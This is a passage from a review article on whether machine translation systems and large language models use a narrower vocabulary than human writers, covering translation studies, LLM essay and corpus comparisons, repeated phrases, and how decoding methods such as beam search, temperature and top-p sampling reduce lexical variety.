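The systems in both studies learned from a single kind of text and are tiny by current standards. Other researchers soon looked at larger ones. Vanmassenhove and colleagues cite Antonio Toral, who measured 18 leading systems on six language pairs in 2019 and came to similar conclusions. Toral mainly studied machine translation that people had corrected by hand. Its vocabulary was less varied than that of human translation, but more varied than that of uncorrected machine translation.

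Fu and Nederhof (2021), in *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation*, used Google Translate to translate about 30,000 sentences of news commentary from each of three languages into English. The machine translations had an MTLD of 62.0 from Czech, 62.5 from German and 61.1 from Russian, compared with 63.8, 64.6 and 64.5 for the human translations. These gaps of 3% to 5% are close to those of the parliamentary Transformers on the same measure. MTLD covers only short stretches of text, so these scores don't measure how many rare words Google Translate dropped.

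Fu and Nederhof also trained programs to distinguish human from machine translations. The better one, based on the language model BERT, recognised 87% to 90% of machine sentences but only 65% to 69% of human ones. They suspected that human text is harder to recognise because its vocabulary is more varied, which makes any one sentence less typical. To test this, they replaced rare words in the human translations with similar, more common ones until the MTLD fell to about 43, well below that of the machine text. A simpler program that uses three-word sequences then became better at recognising human sentences than machine ones. The BERT program still recognised machine sentences more easily, so differences in vocabulary explain only part of what makes machine translations recognisable.

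The evidence against a general loss is strongest in German. In *Machine vs. Human*, Shaitarova, Göhring and Volk (2023) translated seven text collections into German with Google Translate, DeepL, Microsoft Azure and a small commercial engine that specialises in German. The small engine had the highest TTR on two sets of news and mixed texts from annual translation competitions, though only narrowly on one. On the 2022 set it scored 0.203, against 0.192 and 0.198 for two human translations. On Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre*, all four engines matched or beat the published German translation on TTR and MTLD. Google Translate had an MTLD of 137, compared with 127 for the human translator.

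Human translators used a clearly more varied vocabulary than the engines in three collections: sentences translated by volunteers, articles from a Swiss bank's magazine, and Alpine writing by many mountaineers. In the Alpine texts, the human TTR was 0.095 and the engines' were between 0.081 and 0.086. All three collections contain the work of many people, whereas *Jane Eyre* has one author and, in this edition, one German translator. A machine can match the range of one translator, who has one set of habits, but many translators together use many more words, and no single engine in the study matched them.

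Some of these results are uncertain. Shaitarova and colleagues believe that most of the bank's articles were first written in German, which would make the "human translation" there largely original writing. The Alpine texts contain scanning errors, which can create false types. Both problems favour the human texts in the comparison. Errors may also have raised the small engine's diversity, since it had the lowest score for translation quality in six of the seven collections, and wrong words can raise diversity as easily as well-chosen ones. *Jane Eyre* was probably in the engines' training data.

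Shaitarova and colleagues conclude that lexical impoverishment will probably not be the main problem with machine translation in future. That may be right for totals, but their example of the English word "meeting" suggests otherwise. The word occurs 119 times in the English version of the bank's magazine. The human-written German text uses several words for it fairly evenly, while the engines tend to use one.

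### Large language models

Most people who translate with a chatbot now use a large language model that learned translation as one of many skills. There is less evidence on how varied the vocabulary of these translations is, and the results are mixed.

In *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026) had four models translate English news, literature and poetry into Dutch, using 1,000 sentences of each. The models were three large language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Jamba 1.5) and mBART, an older multilingual translation network. The machine translations scored high on lexical and grammatical richness for literature, but not for news or poetry.

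The poetry result is hard to interpret because the Dutch poems in that dataset are the originals and the English versions are translations, so the models' output was compared with the work of Dutch poets instead of Dutch translators. The models also ran with different randomness settings. Jamba always chose the most probable next token, while GPT-4o sampled at its default setting, so a difference between models could come from the settings as much as from the models themselves.

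Shterionov and colleagues warn that a high lexical diversity score for a single machine text does not show that machine translation is diverse overall. A large language model learns from many people's writing, so one of its texts can draw on more words than one person's text does. They therefore also trained classifiers and clustering programs on the translations, which easily separated human from machine text but were less able to tell the models apart. If different models write similar Dutch, a reader who uses several chatbots will see less variety than one who reads several human translators.

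Yao and Fan (2025), in *An entropy-based study of Simplification in ChatGPT translations*, used the entropy of word frequencies to compare human, neural and ChatGPT translations of political, fictional and academic texts from Chinese into English. ChatGPT's translations had higher entropy than the neural system's in all three genres, so language models do not necessarily have the same losses as the older system. Political and academic translations still showed signs of simplified vocabulary.

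In *GenAIese*, Zou, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 translate 3,498 sentences from 11 academic papers from English into Chinese. GPT-4o's translations had the higher TTR, but DeepSeek-V3's scored better on an automatic measure of quality. In the parliamentary experiments, better systems tended to produce more varied translations, but this link may not hold for language models. The result doesn't show how either model compares with a human translator.

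Technical terms usually call for consistency, but human translators still vary them more than machine translation systems do. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that when the source kept the same term, the human reference translation introduced a different word in 9.9% of cases, compared with about 3% to 5% for the systems. When the source switched to a different word, the human translation also switched 63% of the time, and two of the systems did so 57% and 60% of the time. The systems' consistency may therefore be an advantage for technical terms, though it would count against them on any diversity measure.

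Researchers disagree about machine translation of literature, where a narrow vocabulary should matter most. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2025) finds that published human translations consistently beat those of language models, and that even the newest models it tested were considerably more literal and less diverse. It also finds that the usual ways of judging translations can hide the difference. Student evaluators using a detailed error-marking scheme rated nearly 60% of the human translations as equal to or worse than the machine versions. When evaluators only had to pick the best and worst versions, they identified the human translation 80% to 100% of the time.

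*Exploring AI's performance in literary autobiography translation* is more favourable to machine translation. It compares human translators with Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and ranks ChatGPT-4o closest to the humans. That ranking combines vocabulary with other features, such as sentence structure and readability, so it is weak evidence about vocabulary alone.

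Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested a more recent system that used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 together to translate, review and revise over several rounds. Fifteen keen readers compared its English with professional translations of the openings, about 7,600 words each, of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Two readers judged each book without knowing which version was which. Asked which version had the more varied or expressive word choice, they chose the human version 18 times and the machine version 10 times, with two ties. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The question also combined variety with expressiveness, and a reader cannot see which words a system never uses.

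The same readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, so they did notice a difference. Vocabulary seems to have contributed modestly to it. Readers complained about sentence structure in 15 of the 30 readings of the machine versions. Bland wording was among the most common complaints only for the human translations, where it came up in 5 of 30 readings.

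## Do large language models use fewer different words than people?

Unlike a translation system, a chatbot writing an essay chooses the content as well as the words, so the fair comparison is with people doing the same writing task. Recent chatbots usually use a wider range of words than people do within a single text, but a narrower range across thousands of texts. Studies that seem to contradict each other often differ in which of these they measured, although part of the disagreement has other causes.

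Most published studies find that they do. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviewed 44 comparisons of machine and human text. Nearly all of those that measured lexical diversity found it lower in the machine text, and only two found it higher. One of the two still found less variety among function words, which are grammatical words such as "although" and "before". The agreement among these studies is weak evidence about current chatbots. Of the 44 studies, 25 used text from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, 40 looked at English, and only nine tried more than one prompt.

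### Within a single text

The best evidence that machine texts are more varied comes from *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, in which Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis gave the same essay question to 240 people and four ChatGPT models. The question came from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and asked whether broad knowledge of many subjects is better than specialising in one. Half of the people were native speakers, and their education ranged from high school to a doctorate. Each model answered 30 times. The table gives the average for each model and the range of averages for eight groups of people. Inflected forms of a word count as one word.

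| Writer | Essay length in words | Different words in the essay | Different words per 50-word window | Index of repetitions within 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 266–287 | 127–138 | 38.3–38.7 | 16.1–16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

The machine essays are longer, which by itself raises the number of different words. But o4-mini also uses more different words within a 50-word window, 45 compared with 38 or 39 for people. Its plain type-token ratio (TTR) is also higher, at 0.63 for essays of about 500 words compared with 0.48 for human essays of about 270, even though TTR usually falls as texts get longer.

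The machine essays scored higher than the human essays on all six dimensions measured. The gap was smallest for disparity, which concerns the meanings of the words and on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 did not differ reliably from any group of people. GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, the two newest models, were furthest from the human writers overall. Neither education nor native language made a detectable difference among the people. Lexical diversity varied less among each model's essays than among people's, with a standard deviation on the 50-word score of 0.6 to 0.8 for each model and 1.6 to 2.1 within the human groups.

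The participants were online panel members paid a flat fee, and the researchers suspect that some of them hurried. A newspaper columnist would probably score higher. The result shows that chatbots vary their words more than ordinary adults do when both answer a general question. This comparison also fits the case of a student who hands in a chatbot's essay.

A much broader test had the same result. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, had 18 current models write emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat messages for 112 tasks. They calculated MTLD, which reflects how far a text runs before it becomes repetitive, for 120 outputs per model and type of writing. In all 72 combinations, the model's average was higher than that of a collection of human writing of the same type. For email, the models' averages ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5), compared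 with 101.5 for messages sent by employees of the energy company Enron.

Email is the only one of the four comparisons that deserves much weight. The human social posts are tweets and the human chat messages are often a few words long, and MTLD is unreliable for such short texts. The gap between models and people was widest where the human texts were shortest. The Enron messages and the machine emails are similar in length, but the Enron employees were not answering the same prompts as the models, and an office worker writing to a colleague has little reason to vary the wording.

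*Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025), which describes a large collection of texts for research on emotion, found the opposite with the same measure. Its AI-generated text is much less diverse than its blogs or Reddit posts on both MTLD and the moving-average TTR. However, the study joined all the texts from each source before measuring them, so a stretch that begins in one text can end in another on a different subject, which brings new words. Tweets, which average 21 tokens, reached an MTLD of 252 this way, the highest of any source. Joining cannot explain the whole gap, because blog posts average 200 tokens and machine texts 259, so it raises both scores to a similar degree. The choice of models and prompts may explain the rest, since machine texts written to similar prompts would bring few new words when joined.

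### Across a whole collection

The results reverse for large collections. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared eight million tokens of text from various models with eight million tokens of human writing from the same dataset. The human text contains 122,758 types (distinct words) and the machine text contains 46,260, or 62% fewer.

The human and machine texts do not answer the same prompts, so some of this difference may come from subject matter. Misspellings in the human text are also counted as different words. Massaro repeated part of the analysis without words that occur only once, which removes most misspellings, and word frequencies still fell off more steeply in the machine text.

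Massaro also compared two books. *The Inner Life of an AI*, a "memoir" that ChatGPT wrote in 2022, has 2,316 types in about 31,000 tokens. An excerpt of the same length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American classic, has 4,666. Adams is a demanding standard, but the difference suggests that a loss can appear within the length of a short book.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured how vocabulary grows as a collection gets larger. They used Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 questions and tasks with human answers, and had 12 models write answers to the same prompts. To each set of answers they fitted Heaps' law,

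V = K × n^β

where n is the number of tokens and V the number of types. The exponent β determines how quickly new words keep appearing. It is 0.618 for the human answers and between 0.531 and 0.576 for the models. Doubling the human text therefore adds about 53% more types, while doubling a model's text adds 44% to 49%. At one million tokens, the fitted curves give about 64,000 types for people and 42,000 to 48,000 for the models.

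The curves also suggest the text length beyond which people use more different words than models. K is higher for every model than for people, so each model's curve starts above the human one and falls below it at between about 650 and 12,000 tokens, depending on the model. This agrees with the pattern of machine essays being more varied than human ones individually but less varied as a group. The crossing points are unreliable because the human curve fits short texts badly. It predicts 582 types for a text of 500 tokens, which is impossible.

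A more serious problem is that the human answers average 79 tokens and the models' answers 243. A million human tokens therefore cover about 12,700 questions, and so more subjects and more different words, while a million tokens from the largest Llama 3.1 model cover about 4,200. If both curves hold for all 15,000 questions, Llama's answers contain about 85,000 types and the human answers about 70,000, because Llama writes three times as much. So the model uses fewer different words per million tokens but more for the same set of questions. The count per million tokens is the better guide to how repetitive machine text will seem to someone who reads a lot of it.

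### One model or several

The corpus-level loss may depend on how many models wrote the corpus. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with machine-written versions. The machine versions came from an earlier study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, who had given six base models the headline and the first three words of each paragraph and let them continue. Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed all the texts with the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar whose dictionary has 44,366 entries. Some words have more than one entry. The noun "law", for example, has one for its ordinary use and another for its use before a clause, as in "there is a law that...".

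In samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists used between 5,302 and 6,212 entries that a given model never used, while the model used 2,015 to 2,745 that the journalists never used. This ratio of roughly two to one applies only to entries that one side used and the other did not. The totals must be closer, because they also include the common words that both sides used, although Zamaraeva and colleagues summarise the result by saying that people use roughly twice as many different entries as each model. The journalists' sentences were also longer, which gave them more chances to use different entries.

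The result reversed when the researchers pooled the same number of sentences from all six models. The pooled models used 2,398 entries that the journalists did not, and the journalists used 1,721 that the pooled models did not. Each model must therefore have left out partly different words, many of which were recovered by pooling.

This recovery may not carry over to chatbots. Massaro's machine texts also came from a variety of models, and they still had 62% fewer types than the human texts. The six models in the *New York Times* study were base models from 2023, whereas most text that people now generate comes from models with further training. There is good evidence that these newer models overuse the same words. *Antislop* (2025) lists the words and phrases that each of many models overused most when writing fiction. "Flickered" appeared on 98.5% of the lists. Genre explains part of this,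 because single words were compared with general English, in which "flickered" is rarer than in stories. Genre doesn't as easily explain why "voice barely whisper", a three-word phrase left after removing the small words, was on 68.7% of the lists.

### How a text can gain while the collection loses

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) gives the most direct explanation of why the two levels differ. It compared word frequencies in nine pairs of human and machine collections. In eight pairs, the machine texts were rewrites of the human documents, so both collections covered the same subjects.

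Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^α, where the most common word has rank 1. The larger α is, the more a few words dominate the text. The researchers fitted one α to the core vocabulary and another to the less common words. In eight of the nine pairs, all except a set of scientific papers, the machine text had the smaller α in the core, so it used common words more evenly than people did. Among the less common words, the machine text had the larger α in all nine pairs, so its rare words were even rarer than those in the human text.

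Most words in a 50-word stretch belong to the core vocabulary. If a model uses these words at more even rates, two words picked from the stretch are less likely to be the same, so within-text diversity rises. Words from the long tail seldom occur in any one stretch, so a model can underuse them without lowering within-text diversity. For example, a chatbot might write "crucial", "essential" and "vital" in an essay where a hurried student writes "important" three times. The chatbot's essay is more varied, but if it uses the same three words in its next thousand essays, repeating them adds nothing to the vocabulary of the whole collection.

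Models can also vary their words within one answer while repeating the same phrases across answers. Roongta and colleagues asked each model for up to ten answers to every task and counted how many began with the same five words. About nine in ten of Mistral Large's answers shared their opening, as did a little over half of a typical model's. Greetings explain very little of this, since Mistral Large's repetition score fell only from 91.2 to 90.0 when the researchers removed salutations and headings. Mistral Large still scored in the middle of the models on MTLD, so each of its emails has a normal range of words even though most of them open in nearly the same way.

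In Massaro's eight-million-token collections, about 31% of the four-word sequences in the machine text repeat an earlier one, compared with 11% in the human text. "One of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text. *Antislop* reports a more extreme case from fiction, in which a small Mistral model used the phrase "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 writing prompts.

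Machine texts also resemble one another in style more generally. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 human and 800 machine essays on the same topics. They used two language models that turn each essay into a list of numbers, one placing essays with similar meanings close together and the other placing essays with similar styles close together. The machine essays were about as varied in meaning as the human essays, with average distances between essays of 0.824 and 0.825, but much less varied in style, with average distances of 0.089 and 0.348. This is indirect evidence about vocabulary, because the style model does not count words.

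### Variety of word classes

Some research on "lexical diversity" counts grammatical classes of words. The English Resource Grammar divides its dictionary into 1,398 such classes, called lexical types, which are much finer than "noun" or "verb". One type might contain verbs that take a single object, and another verbs that take a clause, as "said" does in "critics said the plan had failed". The types in a type-token ratio are instead distinct words. A text that uses a hundred different ordinary nouns once each and a text that repeats one such noun a hundred times can have the same distribution of lexical types. The entropy of that distribution therefore measures grammatical variety in the choice of words, and it can rise while the vocabulary shrinks.

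In the *New York Times* study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, each of the six base models used fewer dictionary entries than the journalists, but five of the six had higher entropy. The journalists' entropy was 4.727, while the models ranged from 4.700 for Falcon to 4.877. For sentence constructions, the journalists scored higher than all six models.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, repeated the analysis with articles from early 2025 and six newer, instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The journalists' diversity had barely changed since 2023, but the newer models were less diverse in lexical types than the older base models and the journalists. Adjectives, ordinary nouns and verbs with a single object were typical of the newer models, while pronouns such as "I", "you" and "we" were typical of the older ones. The newer models also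 used a much narrower range of punctuation, and GPT-4o wrote very few quotations.

The decline can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone, because the prompts also changed. The older models simply continued from a headline and three words. The newer ones were told to write as a professional journalist and produce one paragraph of several sentences, for example two or three. That instruction leaves little room for quotations or sentence fragments. In the newer models' output, 1% to 4% of sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with about a third of the journalists' sentences and slightly more of the older models'. This uniformity in sentence length probably explains some of the lost variety in word classes. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers would have to give the same model the same task before and after tuning.

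These results and those from the ChatGPT essays, where newer models used a more varied vocabulary than older ones, can both be true. All four ChatGPT models had received instruction tuning, so the essay study compared generations of chatbots, while Gude and colleagues compared chatbots with base models. The essay study also counted words, whereas Gude and colleagues counted word classes. A newer chatbot may use more synonyms but still put them in the same kinds of grammatical slot.

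### Disagreements that remain

Whether studies measure single texts or collections explains much of the conflict between their findings, but not all of it. Most of the studies in the 2025 survey measured diversity within texts and still found less of it in machine writing. The age of the models explains part of this. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis note that in earlier research, GPT-3.5 and older models often scored below people, and newer models above them. In one comparison of personal stories, GPT-3.5 used a less diverse vocabulary than people did, while GPT-4 used a more diverse one.

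Yet in their own set of essays, even GPT-3.5 varied its words more than people did, so the task and the human writers must also affect the result. Other researchers have found machine poetry less varied than human poetry. The generated documents in *GenTREC* were also less varied than the human ones, most of which were newspaper articles and government documents. Online panel members paid a flat fee set a lower standard for comparison than poets or reporters with editors.

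Text length still complicates comparisons in recent work. In their Dolly data, Schaffelder and Gatt found that people repeated fewer short word sequences within each answer than the models did. The average diversity score was 89 out of 100 for people and about 80 for the models. But half of the human answers were 44 tokens or shorter, which left few chances for repetition.

Text length also confounds the largest comparison in Hindi. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) reports an average TTR of 0.84 for human texts and between 0.40 and 0.60 for eight models. The human texts average 29 words and the machine texts between 115 and 773, so length alone could produce such a gap. Length could also explain why the models used more different words per text (between 48 and 133, against 23 in the human texts). The study therefore provides no evidence either way on whether Hindi chatbots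 have a narrower vocabulary than Hindi writers.

*Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) shows how much text length can distort a comparison between two models. It covers Hausa, a major language of West Africa, and Fongbe, which is spoken mainly in Benin. Gemini had a TTR between 0.81 and 0.96 across tasks, and GPT-4o Mini between 0.46 and 0.71. But Gemini's answers were very short, which raises TTR. Over all its answers, GPT-4o Mini used 13,895 different Hausa words, while Gemini used 3,977. GPT-4o Mini's TTR in Hausa also varied by task, at 0.58 for dialogue and 0.67 for creative writing. The study had no human texts for comparison.

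Outside English, there is better evidence on repeated phrases than on vocabulary size. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examined stories by 20 models for stock phrases that turn the plot halfway through. The most common Spanish phrase appeared in stories by all 20 models, and the most common French phrase in stories by 19. Some repeated phrases are storytelling conventions, so people also checked the 80 leading candidates for overused opening phrases in English and Spanish. They judged 94% to be machine clichés and the rest to be conventions, such as "once upon a time".

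## How does the way output is chosen reduce variety?

Decoding methods that always look for the most probable text can drop usable words even when the model has learned to use them as often as people do.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable subword unit at every step, which does not always produce the most probable sentence. Suppose a Spanish translation could start with "La" (probability 0.6) or "El" (0.4), and the most probable ending has a probability of 0.5 after "La" and 0.9 after "El". Greedy decoding starts with "La" and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.30, although the one starting with "El" has a probability of 0.36. Beam search, which often keeps four or five partial translations, would keep both openings and return the more probable sentence.

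Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Many systems adjust them first with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′(*y*) = p(*y*)^(1/T) / Σ p(*z*)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible units *z*. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one makes probable units more probable still, and a temperature close to 0 gives greedy decoding.

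Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, discards improbable units. It keeps the smallest set of the most probable units whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales their probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because they found that language models have an unreliable "tail" of improbable units. Even if only one draw in fifty is a bad unit, a sentence of 25 units has a 40% chance of containing at least one.

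### A worked example

Suppose a model translates "also" into Spanish as "también" with a probability of 0.6, "además" with 0.3 and "igualmente" with 0.1, and these invented probabilities are the same in every sentence. The table shows how often each word would appear.

| Decoding method | también | además | igualmente | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
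| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Top-p, with p = 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Greedy decoding or beam search | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model gives "también" a probability of 0.6, "además" 0.3 and a third word 0.1, greedy decoding and beam search write "también" every time, and the other two words never appear. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises "también" to about 0.78 and lowers "además" to 0.20 and the third word to 0.02. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.85 keeps "también" and "además", which together reach 0.9, and drops the third word.

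Temperature 0.5 and top-p sampling reduce variety in different ways. At temperature 0.5, "igualmente" still appears about 22 times in 1,000 sentences. Top-p removes it completely, but the remaining words are more evenly balanced and the entropy is higher. Top-p would therefore score lower than temperature 0.5 on a count of distinct words but higher on a measure of evenness.

Real systems rarely reach 100%, because the probabilities change with the sentence. "Además" may be the most likely choice at the start of a sentence that adds a new argument, and search will select it there. Use falls most for words that are seldom the most likely choice. This fits the earlier figures for "also", where the Transformer used "además" about a third as often as people did, but "igualmente" only about a twentieth.

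### A test with a known answer

The example assumes that the model has learned the human proportions. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* by creating artificial synonyms. For each of ten words in the target language, they replaced every occurrence in the training data with one of two new words, chosen at random at a fixed rate, then trained a translation system on the result. Nothing in a source sentence could indicate which new word had been chosen, so a good model would predict each one at its rate in the training data.

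Plain sampling reproduced the rates closely, while beam search overused the more common word and underused the less common one. This is the clearest evidence that beam search exaggerates a majority, because the experimenters set the true rates themselves and sampling showed that the model had learned them.

The same pattern appeared with ordinary words. For 300,000 sentences from the English–French training data, sampled translations had roughly the same word frequencies as the human ones, except for extremely rare words. Beam search overused frequent words and underused rarer ones.

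Search can also amplify rare patterns in the training data. Between 1% and 2% of the "translations" in Ott and colleagues' training data were copies of the source sentence. Beam search produced copies in 2.9% of cases when it kept five partial translations and 3.5% when it kept 20. The probability of a good translation is divided among many possible wordings, while a copy has only one, and after about three copied words the model was almost certain to continue copying. A single copy can therefore be more probable than any single translation, even if translations are far more probable as a group.

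### Why the likeliest text is unusual

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 throws is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every throw. But the chance of seeing that sequence is less than one in 10²², and a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, if "también" has a probability of 0.6 in 100 different places, the most likely text uses it all 100 times, which is the least variety possible, while a typical text uses it about 60 times.

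Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, used this kind of argument to defend translation models against criticisms based on beam search. ("MAP decoding" means searching for the most likely output.) They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 translations of every test sentence by plain sampling. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples together covered only 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On Nepali and Sinhala texts of a different kind from the training data, they covered less than 1%.

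Because probability is spread this thinly, the model often has only a small chance of sampling the beam search output. That output appeared among the 1,000 samples for 54% to 92% of the held-out sentences, but for only 5% to 8% of the Nepali and Sinhala sentences of a different kind. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the most likely translation is "essentially arbitrary", and that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution.

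However, a translation with a low probability can still be good. If a model is 90% sure of each of 20 words, the whole sentence has a probability of only 12%. Professional translators who compared Ott and colleagues' English–French beam search output with human translations preferred the machine's version 46% of the time and the human's 42%. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that the most likely output is a poor basis for judging a model, but examines what causes bad outputs of this kind and whether searching for the most likely output can still be useful.

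For lexical diversity, the quality of the most likely translation matters less than whether many such translations together have the word frequencies of human text. Eikema and Aziz also tested this by comparing the frequencies of words and word pairs in translations with those in the training data. Human translations usually matched best, followed by sampled translations and then beam search.

When news was translated from English into German, a single sampled translation scored 20.5 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search scored 34.9. This gap explains why developers accept the loss of variety that comes with beam search.

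### How much search costs in translation

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*. They translated between German and English and from French to English with the same kind of network that Ott and colleagues had used. Search scored 14 BLEU points higher than plain sampling from the same fully trained model.

Some of this gain arises because BLEU gives higher scores to a system that always writes the most likely word, even when other words would also be correct, as in the opening "picture" example. The rest probably comes from avoiding the bad units that sampling sometimes draws.

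Sampling at a temperature of 1 came much closer to human word use than beam search did. Roberts and colleagues compared each word's share of the sampled text with its share in human translations and added up the differences. The total was about the same as the difference between two sets of human text. As they lowered the temperature, BLEU rose and the word frequencies moved away from the human ones. A simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared could not tell samples at temperature 1 from human translations, but it identified beam search output with more than 60% accuracy. A classifier based on the language model BERT did better, so sampled translations still differed from human ones in some ways.

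Their best-known result concerns pronouns in translation from German to English. For "she", recall (the share of a word's uses in the human translation that the system also produces) was 0.35 with sampling and 0.04 with beam search. For "her", it was 0.33 and 0.02. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never did the reverse.

These figures come from two models with different amounts of training. Roberts and colleagues wanted both systems to have the same BLEU score, 16.2, so that a difference in overall quality could not explain the result. To lower the beam search score that far, they stopped training its model after it had seen a third of the training sentences, once each. The model used for sampling was fully trained. German "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you", and a barely trained model may not yet have learned the clues that distinguish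 them. It would then fall back on the more common pronouns regardless of the decoding method. The gap between 0.35 and 0.04 therefore combines the effects of search and too little training, and the experiment cannot separate them.

Their other experiments support the direction of the effect, though not its size. With fully trained models, lowering the temperature or using beam search increased the share of whichever gender was already more common in the training data. That gender was male in English but female in German, where "sie" is so common because it has several meanings.

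Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, provide a better test of whether search discards correct words that the model could produce. They translated English sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of a person described by their job, and kept the 20 translations that beam search found for each. The top translation had the right gender in 59% of cases in German, 46% in Spanish and 47% in Hebrew. When they used the known gender to pick the best match from the 20, accuracy rose to 74%, 64% and 59%. The model was unchanged, so it had produced many correct forms but ranked them too low. Choosing from the 20 did not correct the remaining errors.

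### Sentence structure and label smoothing

Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, studied grammatical variety in machine and human translation. They trained Transformers to translate English into French, German and Chinese, and compared the output with human translations of a million sentences for each language. A parser labelled the grammatical roles of content words in the English sentences and their translations. For each English structure, they then calculated the entropy of the corresponding target structures, which is high when translators render the English structure in many ways.

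Beam search output varied less in sentence structure than human translation in all three languages, by between 5.9% (Chinese) and 22.2% (French). It also kept the English structure more often. By one of two definitions of a structure, the French beam search translations kept it 44.7% of the time, compared with 37.9% for human translators. These figures do not show that beam search reduces vocabulary by a similar amount, but they are relevant to the other sense of machine translationese, wording that follows the source too closely.

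The increase in literal structures was largest when people used the literal structure about half the time. Amplification of a majority would produce this pattern, because a structure that people already use 95% of the time has little room to grow.

But search also increased the use of literal structures that people used only occasionally, and Luo and colleagues suspect that something in the design of translation systems causes this. There may be a simpler explanation. If a literal structure has a probability of 30% and ten freer ones have 7% each, search will always select the literal one because it is the likeliest single choice.

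Plain sampling, by contrast, produced translations that were more varied in structure and less literal than human ones. Taken at face value, this means the model had learned at least as much variety as people have, and beam search removed it. Luo and colleagues suggest another possible cause, a training technique called label smoothing.

Ordinary training teaches the model to give the unit the human wrote a probability of 1. Label smoothing, with the usual setting of 0.1, teaches it to give that unit about 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary of tens of thousands of units. Developers use it because it tends to raise scores under beam search.

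In the "also" example, a model that matched these targets exactly would give "también" 0.54, "además" 0.27 and "igualmente" 0.09. The remaining 0.10 would be spread over all the other units, nearly all of which would make no sense there. Search is unaffected because "también" is still the most likely unit, but plain sampling would pick one of these other units about one time in ten. A real model will not match its targets exactly, but the effect should be in the same direction.

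Roberts and colleagues trained models with and without label smoothing. Smoothing hardly changed beam search output, but it lowered the BLEU scores of sampled translations and moved their word frequencies further from human ones. The close match between sampled and human word frequencies therefore applies to models trained without smoothing.

Luo and colleagues trained all their models with label smoothing of 0.1, so some of the extra variety in their samples may be noise, and it is unclear how much good variety the models had learned. Their comparison between beam search and human translation is still valid because it does not involve sampling. Eikema and Aziz sampled from models trained without label smoothing, and their samples usually came close to the human translations.

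Label smoothing may also explain a result from Ott and colleagues, who found that two human translations of the same sentence overlapped more than two translations sampled from a model, with a BLEU of 44.5 against 28.6 for English to French. They concluded that translation models spread probability over too many sentences. Roberts and colleagues reply that this is an obvious consequence of label smoothing, and that Ott and colleagues did not report whether they had used it.

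### What the loss on training sentences can show

In 2019, Vanmassenhove and colleagues argued that the vocabulary their systems lost when tested on their own training sentences "can only be attributed to the algorithm itself". Testing on training sentences does rule out some other explanations, such as words missing from the training data or a change of subject between training and testing.

However, "the algorithm" includes both training and decoding, and the test cannot separate them. Vanmassenhove and colleagues describe neural translation as finding the most likely word at each step, so their explanation already assumes some form of search. The test also does not rule out the training data as a cause, because the data determine which word is the most common and therefore which word search selects.

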